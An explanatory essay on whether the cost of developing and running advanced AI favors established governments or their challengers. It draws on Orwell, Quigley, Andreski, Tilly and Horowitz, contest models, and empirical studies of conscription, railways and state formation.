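# Does the cost of advanced AI favor established states or their challengers?

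## Which costs matter, and for whom?

An old argument in political history holds that weapons only a rich government can afford strengthen governments, while weapons almost anyone can buy or make strengthen the people who resist them. George Orwell's examples were the tank and the musket. Artificial intelligence is hard to place in either group. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few besides large companies and wealthy states can afford. Yet if the developer then publishes the finished model, anyone else can download a copy at little cost.

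When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it looked like one of Orwell's tanks to Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union. By August 2025, he writes in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, the matter was much less clear. More companies could build models, and compressed versions did useful work on local machines, so he saw some hope that the technology would end up closer to the musket. The question is difficult partly because "cost" can mean the expense of developing a model, copying it or running it, and different people pay for each.

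### What the money pays for

A general-purpose AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one node in a large network influences another. In training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a main stage that lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Further training then refines the model for particular uses, partly with human feedback. The computing power involved is called compute and is measured in operations or chip-hours. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

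Inference means using a trained model, for example to plan a trip. A developer pays the training cost once, however many copies run afterwards, while the inference cost is paid for every answer and rises with the amount of work. Newer "reasoning" systems use more compute at inference because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a model's quality now depends partly on how much its user can spend.

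Inference costs matter even more with AI agents. An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little human help. One agent may work for hours, and its owner may run many at once, which makes the bill more like a recurring payroll than a one-time purchase.

Who may run a model depends on how its developer releases it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and answers users' requests, so it can charge users, monitor them or turn them away. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full description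 of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A developer can meet that standard and still keep the training data private. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall the weights later, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could with a closed model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the benefits and risks are linked. Countries and organizations that could never train a model can download a smaller one that runs on conventional servers, but the freedom that lets them adapt it also lets others misuse it.

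*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a 2026 paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that open weights are free to download but replace the developer's usage fees with the costs of compute, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheap model that produces many false leads can cost more overall than an expensive one, because somebody has to sort through them. The paper recommends comparing the total cost of a job at a fixed standard of quality. It covers only software flaws, but the same comparison applies to a militia or a ministry that has to check a model's output.

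### Getting in and getting ahead

"Can they afford it?" may mean either who can take part at all or how much a richer actor gains by spending more. The first depends on the entry cost, the least an actor must spend to have a usable version of a technology. The second depends on returns to scale, the extra effect an actor gets from further spending on a technology it already has. Familiar weapons show that entry cost and returns to scale vary independently.

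| | Further spending adds little | Further spending adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to enter** | Assault rifle: one per fighter is enough | Small attack drone: a thousand can swamp defenses that stop ten |
| **Costly to enter** | Nuclear weapon: a modest arsenal already deters | Fighter jet: more aircraft, pilots and tankers can win control of the air |

The Kalashnikov is the standard example of a cheap weapon. According to Prospect Journal's *How Much for a Kalashnikov?* (2011), its price in one rural Kenyan town fell from 15 cows in 1986 to four in 2005, as large numbers of unlicensed local copies entered the market. Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007) used the rifle to study arms prices because its basic design has not changed since 1947. A rich government therefore gets much the same gun as a poor militia, and can use only as many as it has people to carry them.

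A state needs an industrial program to build its first nuclear weapon, but each additional weapon adds less. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (The National Interest) that the United States has "far more warheads than deterrence requires". Fighter jets are expensive both to acquire and to keep flying. 24/7 Wall St.'s *4 Ways AI Will Redefine Warfare* (2025) gives an estimate of $2 trillion for sustaining the American F-35 program through 2070, and few countries can afford to operate the aircraft at all.

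Drones are the most disputable entry in the table. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, puts the price of the Russian Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, at $30,000 to $35,000. Its targets are often worth millions. Those figures are enough to decide which row drones belong in, but the column depends on whether mass production overwhelms defenses faster than money improves them, and armies are still finding that out.

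AI has no single place in the table because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. AI's returns to scale differ by application. A security service that wants to read a whole country's messages can use every copy of a model it can pay for, while a dissident who needs one leaflet translated gains nothing from extra copies.

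### An invented contest

In a hypothetical case, a state has a budget of 1,000 and a rebel group has a budget of 1. If a weapon has an entry cost of 2, the group cannot get it. If there is no entry cost and effect is proportional to spending, the group can get the weapon, but the state gets 1,000 times the effect. If effect instead grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money brings only twice the effect, the state's advantage falls to the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

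Entry can become cheaper without reducing the advantage of the rich, and the reverse is also possible. With the entry cost back at 2 units, halving all prices lets the state buy 2,000 units and the group buy 2, just enough to enter. If effect is proportional to units, the state still has 1,000 times the group's effect. If prices instead stay the same and effect grows with the square root of units, wealth matters far less among those who can take part, but the group is still one unit short of entry and has no effect.

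The arithmetic comes from a formula economists use for contests, which Hirshleifer (1989) gives in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* as p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)ᵐ. C₁ and C₂ are the resources the two sides commit, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning, or their shares of the prize. The exponent m measures how strongly the ratio of resources affects the outcome. The invented rebels, with a thousandth of the state's resources, have about a 3 percent chance at m = 0.5 and about a 0.1 percent chance at m = 1. At m = 2, the odds in the state's favor would be a million to one. When m is below 1, each further unit of effort brings less than the one before, while above 1 returns increase at first.

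Hirshleifer thought formulas based on the ratio of the two sides' commitments suited something close to an ideal battlefield, with full information and nowhere to hide. Where there are sanctuaries, poor information and a victor who tires, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the commitments: p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁))), where k again measures the weight of mass. Those conditions seem closer to an insurgency. If k is 0.004 (another invented number), the rebels have about a 1.8 percent chance of winning whether they spend their 1 unit or nothing. Halving all prices doubles the gap between the two sides from 999 units to 1,998, and the rebels' chance drops to about 0.03 percent. The same price cut leaves the odds unchanged under the ratio formula, so no one can infer the political effect of cheap AI from its price alone.

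*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a similar pair of effects in AI training. Better chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. As a result, a given level of performance gets cheaper (the "access effect"), and a given sum buys a better model (the "performance effect"). If an ability requires a certain level of performance, the largest investor reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and last an individual, by which time the largest investor has moved well beyond it.

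The model is conceptual, and in its basic form each actor can use only what it trains itself. Releasing an AI system's weights breaks that assumption, because others can then use the system without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues also expect the leader's advantage to shrink wherever performance reaches a ceiling beyond which a better system is no more useful in practice. Even there, they observe, a large investor can run more copies, or faster ones. Published weights immediately lower the cost of entry, but anyone who wants to run a million copies still needs the chips.

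A state may spend only part of its budget on a conflict. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith report in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones because they have reason to spend a larger share of their resources on the fight. The richer side pulls ahead only when conflict is decisive enough. If the invented state spends just 10 of its 1,000 on the rebels, who spend everything, it outspends them ten to one. It can spend more if the rebels start to frighten it, but it would have to cut other spending or raise more money.

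Attack and defense also benefit differently from extra spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In these models, when both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at low levels of spending because it can exploit gaps in the defense, and the defender benefits at high levels because it has enough to close them. A wall along a whole border, for example, is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI and robotics to work partly by increasing the number of weapons that actors can field and the number of flaws they can discover. If so, the same fall in price could favor attackers at first and defenders later. These results are theoretical and don't predict when that shift would happen.

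### Who counts, and what "favors" means

An incumbent state is an existing government, democratic or not, with its army, police and tax base. A challenger is anyone who contests its power, including insurgents, terrorists, criminal groups, dissidents, weaker states and, in some arguments, companies. A non-state actor is a challenger that is not a government. The terms are neutral, since a challenger may be a democracy movement or a drug cartel. They are also relative, so a government can be the incumbent in relation to its own dissidents and a challenger to a stronger neighbor.

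Nearly everyone gains something from a useful tool, so a technology favors states or their challengers only if it improves one side's position relative to the other. If AI made a rebel group ten times as effective and the state twenty times as effective, the rebels could do things they couldn't do before but would still lose ground. Press reports that a militia or a fraud ring has started using AI establish only that the group has gained, not whether the state has gained more.

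Relative position, though, depends on results rather than equipment. If a group needs only one successful attack, the state's better models help only if they stop that attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxic agents developed with a middling protein model, for which even a much stronger model may not easily find a cure. In that kind of contest, a modest gain for the weaker side can shift the balance considerably. By contrast, they note that in fields such as algorithmic trading and litigation, a slight lead over an opponent can bring a very large reward.

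### Secure against whom?

Governments face both foreign and internal threats, and protecting themselves from one may expose them to the other. An army strong enough to hold off an invader is usually strong enough to overthrow its own government. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) argues that regimes that fear a coup tend to manage promotions, training, command and information in ways that weaken their forces in war. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) adds that internal threats often dominate these decisions, and that even pressing external dangers may shift a government's priorities only slowly and in part.

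The source of the internal threat also changes. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* used data on how autocrats lost office between 1948 and 2012. It found that the proportion driven out by revolts had tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. Coups had accounted for as much as half of all removals in the 1960s and 1970s, but had since become much rarer. The data end in 2012, so they don't cover the period in which AI might have made a difference. They do suggest that rulers seeking protection have had growing reason to worry about popular revolts as well as coups.

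A technology can therefore strengthen an incumbent at home and weaken it abroad. Software that identifies protest organizers does little against a neighbor's air force. A government that rents such software from a foreign company may become safer from its own citizens but more exposed to the company's home country.

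## How have scholars linked the cost of weapons to who rules?

Scholars have linked the cost of weapons to a government's risk of both revolt at home and conquest from abroad. Orwell was thinking mainly of revolt in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the British weekly Tribune in October 1945. He complained that hardly anyone had asked how difficult the bomb was to make.

### Cheap weapons and the power to revolt

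Orwell thought that an age generally tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive and complicated, and gives ordinary people a chance when that weapon is cheap and simple, though he allowed for exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

The cost of weapons affects who rules because it affects whether subjects can revolt. If subjects refuse an order, the government must ultimately send armed people to enforce it. If the subjects can arm themselves nearly as well, enforcement is expensive and may fail, so the government has reason to demand less. Orwell credited the flintlock musket, which craftsmen could make almost anywhere, with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it. It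 was also cheap, easy to smuggle, and used little ammunition, so Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully.

Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Rifles stayed cheap after armies acquired machine guns, but a band of riflemen could no longer expect to fight a regular battalion on roughly equal terms. Whether a weapon helps the weak therefore depends on both its price and the price of the cheapest thing that defeats it.

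Before the details of the bomb came out, many people had believed that any competent physicist would soon be able to build one. Orwell thought a cheap bomb would have wiped out the distinction between great and small states and greatly weakened governments' power over individuals, and might also have brought back barbarism. President Truman's remarks persuaded him that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort. He predicted that two or three giant states would tacitly agree never to use the bomb on each other and would keep it as a threat against people who couldn't retaliate. Large wars might stop, but these states would be in a permanent "cold war", with their rulers safe from conquest and from their own subjects.

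The American historian Carroll Quigley made the same idea more exact in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), published after his death. He counted a weapon as cheap if an ordinary man could buy it with no more than a year's savings, and as easy to use if such a man could master it in weeks or months. He called weapons that are both cheap and easy to use "amateur" and those that are expensive and difficult to use "specialist".

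Carroll Quigley's main examples of amateur weapons were the Winchester rifle and the Colt revolver of about 1880. An American could buy either for not much more than a hundred dollars and learn to use it within weeks, and no government could buy anything better. His main examples of specialist weapons were the knight and the castle of about 1100. Fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them, they took years of training to use well, and each mounted fighter needed the labor of more than a hundred peasants to support him.

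The training requirement changes some of Orwell's classifications. English longbowmen practiced for years, so the longbow was cheap but not an amateur weapon by Quigley's test. If price is measured against savings, a weapon can also become democratic because people get richer. Greek ironworking was expensive until about 600 BC. Then the price of iron fell while living standards rose, and a substantial share of men in most Greek areas could afford a foot soldier's equipment. In southern and eastern Europe in the nineteenth century, incomes rose so slowly that machine guns and rapid-firing artillery arrived before most people could afford a good gun.

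Quigley paired each period of weapons with a period of politics:

| Dominant weapons | Prevailing politics |
|---|---|
| Amateur, to 3000 BC | Democratic, to 2500 BC |
| Specialist, 3000–600 BC | Authoritarian, 2500–500 BC |
| Amateur, 600–400 BC | Democratic, 500–350 BC |
| Specialist, 400 BC–AD 1780 | Authoritarian, 350 BC–AD 1830 |
| Amateur, 1780–1917 | Democratic, 1830–1934 |
| Specialist, from 1917 | Authoritarian, from 1934 |

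Politics lags behind weapons by 500 years in the first row of Quigley's table and by 17 in the last. Lags that vary this much could make the scheme fit many different histories. The last row also fits poorly, since Quigley was writing in the 1970s, when North America and most of Western Europe were democratic. He admitted that the table leaves out organization and morale and covers mainly the West.

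He also disagreed with Orwell about the musket. In his account, guns were expensive and hard to use for more than four centuries after 1350, and they made people equal in power only when mass production supplied a cheap and convenient handgun in the nineteenth century. Yet he starts his amateur period in 1780 and counts Concord, Saratoga and Valmy, all battles of the musket era, as early signs of the threat to authority, so he agrees with Orwell more about when the change happened than about why.

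Quigley's distinction between attack and defense limits what price can explain. He defined a superior defensive weapon as one that lets its owner say "No" to an order and enforce the refusal. Where defense is strong, political units become smaller and more numerous, whatever the weapons cost. Castles were expensive, but they were defensive, and they didn't strengthen the king. Desierto and Koyama's *Castles* (2026) treats medieval order as the work of a coalition between a king and barons who had their own armies and incomes, and whose most important resource was the castle. Expensive weapons concentrate power in whoever can pay for them, and in 1100 that included many people who could defy the crown.

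The other distinction is between killing people and making them obey. A policeman can choose how hard to hit someone with a baton, but a soldier can't adjust the force of a grenade. Quigley observed that a soldier with an automatic rifle can shoot a prisoner who refuses to get into a truck, but shooting him doesn't get him into the truck. Orwell didn't address this problem in his forecast about subject peoples. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads when it failed in Vietnam. In Quigley's view, it failed because it killed individual people without breaking up the Viet Cong's organization, which it had trouble even recognizing.

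### How many people a ruler needs

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski started from soldiers instead of weapons. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog post on his book *Military Organization and Society* (1954), quotes his thesis that military organization shapes society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence". He regarded wealth as a derivative kind of power. He argued that those who control armed force almost always form the top layer of society, whether they command troops themselves or pay others to do it.

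His best-known concept is the military participation ratio, the share of a population that takes part in war. A ruler who needs most of the country's able-bodied men has to give them something in return, such as land, pay or political rights. If a small force of specialists is enough, everyone else loses that leverage. Suppose a ruler governs ten million people. If he needs a million soldiers, about half of all families will have a man in the army, and he can't risk angering them all. If he needs 50,000, he can recruit them from one loyal province and pay them well.

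In this mechanism, people bargain with the state over their military service. They don't need to be able to win a revolt, because they can threaten to stop cooperating. Price matters only indirectly. A conscript can't buy a tank, but a state that needs a million conscripts to crew, supply and follow its tanks still depends on them. When a state relies on a small professional army, the rest of the population has no such hold over the government, even if rifles are cheap. The size of an army also depends on things other than weapons, such as transport, since no government could move and feed armies of millions before it had railways. Quigley similarly noticed that when men walked to war, a larger part of the community had to fight and power spread more widely, whereas a mounted minority could dominate everyone else.

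Andreski did not think mass armies were enough to make a society equal. According to Liberty and Power, he expected armies to combine broad mobilization with strict subordination and strong cohesion, which would produce larger states with steeper hierarchies. A conscript whose officers can have him shot for refusing an order has little power to negotiate. Andreski also thought organized forces were gaining power relative to unarmed populations, and that better transport had made it fairly easy to keep the whole world subjugated. He doubted that even the United States would stay liberal if it came to rule everyone else.

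Groups also differ in what they gain from military service. Black Americans, for instance, served in large numbers in both world wars and came home to segregation. Yagil Levy, who studies relations between armies and societies, uses "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rewards in civilian life, above all rights. He treats the participation ratio as one of five variables that affect this ability. Anything that lets a ruler fight or keep order with fewer people makes it harder for everyone to gain rights through service, which is why some writers worry about AI.

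### Who could pay for guns and walls

Economic historians have developed a different theory, based on rulers' need for money as well as soldiers. In *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, Bean (1973) set out to explain the rise of the European nation-state as part of explaining the continent's economic growth. According to one of his sources, the Spanish royal treasury's revenue rose more than 27-fold between 1470 and 1504. Mangini and Petroff (2022) write in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* that Bean attributed such growth to changes in the technology of war, which gave states a reason to develop their ability to tax.

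The American sociologist Charles Tilly described a cycle in which "war made the state and the state made war". A ruler who feared a neighbor needed troops and guns. To pay for them he needed taxes, and to collect taxes he needed officials, records and courts. These made him stronger in the next war, and if he won it he had more land and towns to tax. Wealth can also lead to war, because a ruler with a full treasury can afford to start one.

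Mangini and Petroff use gunpowder to explain why this cycle began in Europe when it did. Medieval builders made town walls tall and fairly thin because extra stone was more useful for height than for thickness. These walls worked well, and most cities that fell in that period fell to uprisings from within. Heavy cannonballs broke such walls, most famously at Constantinople in 1453, where the Ottomans used a giant gun designed by the Hungarian gunmaker Orban.

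Defenders had no answer until about 1525, when Italian engineers settled on low, thick walls with projecting, tapered edges that gave their guns a clear field of fire. Historians call this design the *trace italienne*. Attackers again had to surround a city and starve it out, which was slow and extremely expensive. The walls were expensive too. Siena finished its new walls in 1553, before the Florentine army arrived, but it had spent so much on them that it couldn't hire enough mercenaries to defend them, and it soon surrendered. Antwerp began rebuilding its walls in 1542 and never recovered financially, which weakened its defense in the religious wars of the 1560s.

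Cities could in principle have shared the cost of defense through alliances, but Mangini and Petroff give three reasons why this worked badly. Interior cities could enjoy the protection of fortified border cities without paying for it, border cities put their own safety first, and rich interior cities were tempted to build their own walls instead of contributing to the frontier. In the late 1300s the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, seized Danish territory in Sweden and later gave it up because no member would pay to hold it. A state, by contrast, could tax the interior and spend the money at the border.

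Size also helped. A square country 100 kilometers on a side has 400 kilometers of border to fortify and 10,000 square kilometers of land to tax. Doubling the side doubles the border but quadruples the land, so taxes from each square kilometer have to fund only half as much wall.

Under the fiscal scale mechanism, costly weapons favor whoever can raise the most money and spread it over the largest territory. This advantage applies against both foreign rivals and subjects at home. A medieval town generally needed its lord's permission to build a wall, partly because a wall made revolt easier. Once kings had guns that could knock down walls, towns lost that protection, as did barons in their castles.

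The political scientist Scott Abramson, however, uses data on European states between 1100 and 1790 to dispute the claim that war favored large ones. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), he argues that until the French Revolution, anyone with money could hire an army for a season and buy siege guns. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 percent higher than France's. Mangini and Petroff partly agree, since a city rich enough to modernize its walls could stay independent for longer. On either view, the cost of weapons favored rich states, which were not always the largest.

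Tilly also saw that rulers had to bargain for their taxes. Merchants and landowners who paid for wars could demand a say, often through an assembly that had to approve new taxes. An expensive weapon can therefore strengthen a state against its neighbors while making its ruler more dependent on the people who pay for it. Like the dependence on soldiers that Andreski described, this dependence lasts only while the ruler has no other source of supply.

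### Armies that can pay and still fail

Having the money does not guarantee that an army will use it well. In the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the amounts of money and organizational change that a military innovation requires determine how fast it spreads and how it affects the balance of power. He applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The financial requirements depend on the price of each piece of equipment and whether the technology comes from commercial markets or exclusively from military research. The organizational requirements depend on whether the innovation disrupts what the armed service sees as its main task or threatens the standing of an elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots.

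Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it at first imagined carrier planes as spotters for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Britain struggled because its navy was organized around battleships. Horowitz argues that leading militaries often have this trouble, because it is hard to persuade an institution to change when it believes it is already ahead.

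An innovation that costs a lot but fits existing routines should therefore favor rich, established powers. If it costs little but upsets those routines, incumbents can buy it and still lose to newcomers, who have no officers committed to the old ways. This fourth mechanism, organizational fit, can favor either side. A rebel group may have no traditions to defend, but it may also lack the training schools, mechanics and staff officers that some technologies require.

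Horowitz adds that a weapon's effect changes with who else has it. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. He applied the same reasoning to AI in 2018 and left the outcome open. If commercial companies drove the useful advances, military uses would spread quickly and early leaders would gain little. If the important uses came from closed defense research, or if computing costs shut out everyone but the wealthiest, the leaders would pull further ahead, and a strong military that failed to adapt would lose more.

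### The musket and the cannon

The four mechanisms can give different answers about a single weapon. With the musket and the cannon, they disagree even about which side gains.

| Mechanism | What matters | Musket | Cannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to revolt (Orwell, Quigley) | Whether ordinary people can get a weapon that the army can't easily defeat | Helps rebels, once it is cheap and simple | Helps rulers, who can break town walls and castles |
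| Bargaining for service (Andreski) | How many people the ruler needs | Helps subjects, since infantry armies are large | Gives few subjects any leverage, since gunners are few |
| Fiscal scale (Bean, Tilly) | Who can raise the money | Helps states that can pay and feed large armies | Helps the richest rulers, and the few cities that can afford new walls |
| Organizational fit (Horowitz) | Who can change their methods | Helps armies that can drill | Helps rulers who can hire gunmakers and engineers |

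A single musket was simple, but thousands of men firing in coordinated lines needed drill. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* summarizes the historian Michael Roberts's theory that lines of drilled musketeers led to much larger armies, which made war weigh far more heavily on society. Roberts gave much of the credit to Maurice of Nassau in the Netherlands and King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden. His thesis went almost unchallenged until 1976, when Geoffrey Parker argued that he had overstated the Swedish king's importance. If Roberts was right about the larger pattern, the musket strengthened states for generations before American farmers used it against one. Its low price helped rebels, but it was more effective in large numbers, which helped governments that could drill and feed tens of thousands of men.

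The cannon is the clearest case of an expensive weapon, but it did not always protect whoever was already in power. At Constantinople, the attacker's better guns ended an empire that had lasted for about a thousand years. In France, King Charles VII used cannon in the 1430s and 1440s to take back towns from the English. Cannon shifted power toward the side that could pay for more artillery, until new walls made sieges slow again and gave rich defenders back some of their safety.

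In revolutionary France, muskets helped to bring down one state and, within a year, armed a much stronger one. At Valmy in September 1792, an army that included many citizen volunteers stopped the professional troops of Prussia, and the monarchy fell within days. In August 1793 the new government declared mass conscription, and it soon had more men under arms than any French king had fielded. The conscripts also had a claim on their government of the kind that Andreski described. A constitution adopted that summer promised the vote to all adult men, but the government suspended it before it took effect.

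## Does the historical record bear the theory out?

Revolutionary France never gave its men the vote it promised them in 1793, but later governments did extend the vote to men they sent to war. Bismarck gave it to German men over 25 in 1871, just after conscripts had beaten France. Britain relied on volunteers until 1916 and widened the vote in stages. Parliament did not abolish the property requirement for men until 1918, while conscripts were still fighting. These examples favor Andreski's theory that rulers grant rights in return for military service, but the Black American veterans who came home to segregation count against it. A fair test also has to include the years in which nothing changed.

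### Votes for conscripts

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, combined yearly records of conscription, war and voting rights from the early nineteenth century to about 2000. They dropped each country once all its men could vote, which left 1,371 country-years (one country in one year). In this sample, governments extended the male vote to new social classes 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

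Conscription made a large difference in wartime and none in peacetime. After allowing for income, economic growth, urbanization, land ownership and reliance on oil and minerals, the model gives countries without conscription about a 1.5 percent chance of extending the vote each year, whether or not they are at war. With conscription, the chance is 2.3 percent in peacetime, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.5, and 11.9 percent in wartime. If those chances hold in every year of a four-year war, a country with conscription has about a 40 percent chance of extending the vote before the war ends, compared with 6 percent for a country without it.

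A government might extend the vote in exchange for military service, as Andreski thought, or because it fears a revolt by men it has armed and trained. Ingesson and colleagues reasoned that this fear should peak just after a war, when soldiers are free to turn on their rulers. Rulers who fear revolt should also concede more than votes, for instance by letting an elected parliament choose the government. Rulers who are exchanging the vote for service would give it to the people who serve, at the time when service is most dangerous.

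The records better fit the idea that governments gave people the vote in exchange for military service. Across more than 6,000 country-years of authoritarian rule, conscription did not raise the chance of a transition to democracy, even just after a war. It also did not help women gain the vote in reforms that covered only women, and no country in the data conscripted women on a large scale. If conscripting countries had been liberalizing faster for some other reason, women should have benefited too. Canada's 1917 law is the clearest example of the exchange. The government needed conscripts and the public disliked conscription, so Parliament gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including female nurses and soldiers under 21.

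The evidence on timing is less clear. Bismarck's extension came after the fighting, when a government might also have feared its returning soldiers. The model with the full set of controls covers only 837 country-years, about 14 percent of them years of war, so the wartime figure rests on roughly a hundred country-years. The effect also did not extend to protecting democracies from coups, though many people have believed that citizen soldiers would refuse to join one. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973.

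### Railways and the size of armies

Andreski's bargain depends on how many soldiers a ruler needs. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using the 443 country-years in which one of them was at war.

| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
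| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They looked for sudden changes at three dates: 1789, for the French Revolution and its idea of a nation in arms; 1859, when France first made heavy use of railways in a war; and 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. They found no jump after 1789. After 1859, armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population in the military rose by two percentage points. After 1970, that share fell by about as much. Even in France, the revolutionary army of 1794 was only about twice the size of the royal army of 1747, while the army of 1918 was more than six times as large as Napoleon's in 1812.

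Food explains much of the difference. Before railways, an army ate what it could find nearby or haul by wagon, and Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. In the data, each additional thousand kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime.

Governments that wanted large armies might have built more track to carry them, in which case the causation would run the other way. Onorato and colleagues point to research showing that governments under military threat tended to nationalize their railways, but then built fewer new kilometers of track than countries with private networks. The link between track and army size also held in a wider sample of 60 countries. Their evidence on missiles is much weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies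 disappears if both world wars are left out.

Railways affected nineteenth-century politics through the number of people they let rulers mobilize. A network was one of the most expensive things a country could build, and price alone would suggest that it helped rulers at the expense of their subjects. Railways did let rulers rush troops to a rebellious province, but they also let them use millions of ordinary men as soldiers, and countries with more track were more likely to adopt conscription with few exemptions for the rich.

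People can evidently keep rights for at least half a century after losing the bargaining power that helped to win them. Britain phased out conscription around 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, yet neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Dozens of countries became democracies in the decades that followed. If bargaining power of this kind were all that protected voting rights, those rights should have shrunk along with the armies.

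### Iron, horses and empires

A much longer record covers the growth of states themselves. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to compare 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900. They tested 17 possible causes of growth, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and war. To separate cause from coincidence, they predicted each society's condition from its condition a century earlier plus some combination of the 17. They tried every combination, more than 100,000, and penalized the more complicated ones.

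They measured three outcomes: a society's scale, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and the sophistication of its government. An index for the arrival of iron weapons and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three. Farming and other military technology also helped, while trade, irrigation and class conflict added little. Their best equation for scale is

Sₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2Sₜ − 0.04Sₜ² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W

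Here S is scale, on which one point means a tenfold increase in population, territory and the largest settlement. A is farm yield in tons per hectare, L is years since farming began, and W rises from 0 to 2 once a region has both iron and cavalry. The arrival of iron and cavalry therefore adds 0.32 points in the first century, which roughly doubles the size of the society. The squared term slows growth as societies get bigger, so they eventually level off, though at a larger size than before. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of around three million square kilometers arose three or four centuries after cavalry appeared.

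Iron ore is far more common than the copper and tin needed for bronze, so iron weapons became cheaper than bronze ones once smiths had mastered the metal. By Orwell's rule, they should have weakened rulers, but they appeared alongside larger and more elaborate states. This is a problem for the rule but doesn't refute it, because the index combines iron with horses, which were expensive to keep. Turchin and colleagues found that the arrival date of cavalry predicted large empires better than the arrival date of iron.

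The study's three outcomes also count people, ranks and officials, not whether subjects could refuse an order or remove a ruler. Classical Athens and the Persian Empire that invaded it both fought with iron, but in Athens poor citizens voted on war and peace. A state can grow larger and more complex while its people become freer or less free, so the study bears on whether weapons build states but provides little evidence about who controls those states.

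An earlier paper, *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021), tested whether large states also produced better weapons. It found that world population, closeness to the trade routes across Eurasia, ironworking and horse riding played a major part in how sophisticated a society's weapons were, but the society's own population, territory and quality of government did not. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, and the farming empires had to catch up. Both papers use the same databank, Seshat, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. According to a review of this field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity draw on Seshat.

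### Well-armed autocrats

Hariri and Wingender, in *The Perils of Modern Arms*, come closest to testing Orwell's claim. They recorded when countries adopted each of 29 kinds of weapon, from small arms to combat helicopters. Among autocracies with the same income per person, those with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to become democracies. The start of organized resistance made democracy more likely only in countries where weapons had not advanced faster than the economy. They argue that in Western Europe guns and factories advanced together, so rulers and the middle class gained strength at the same time. Rulers elsewhere could import steel artillery long before their countries had steelworks.

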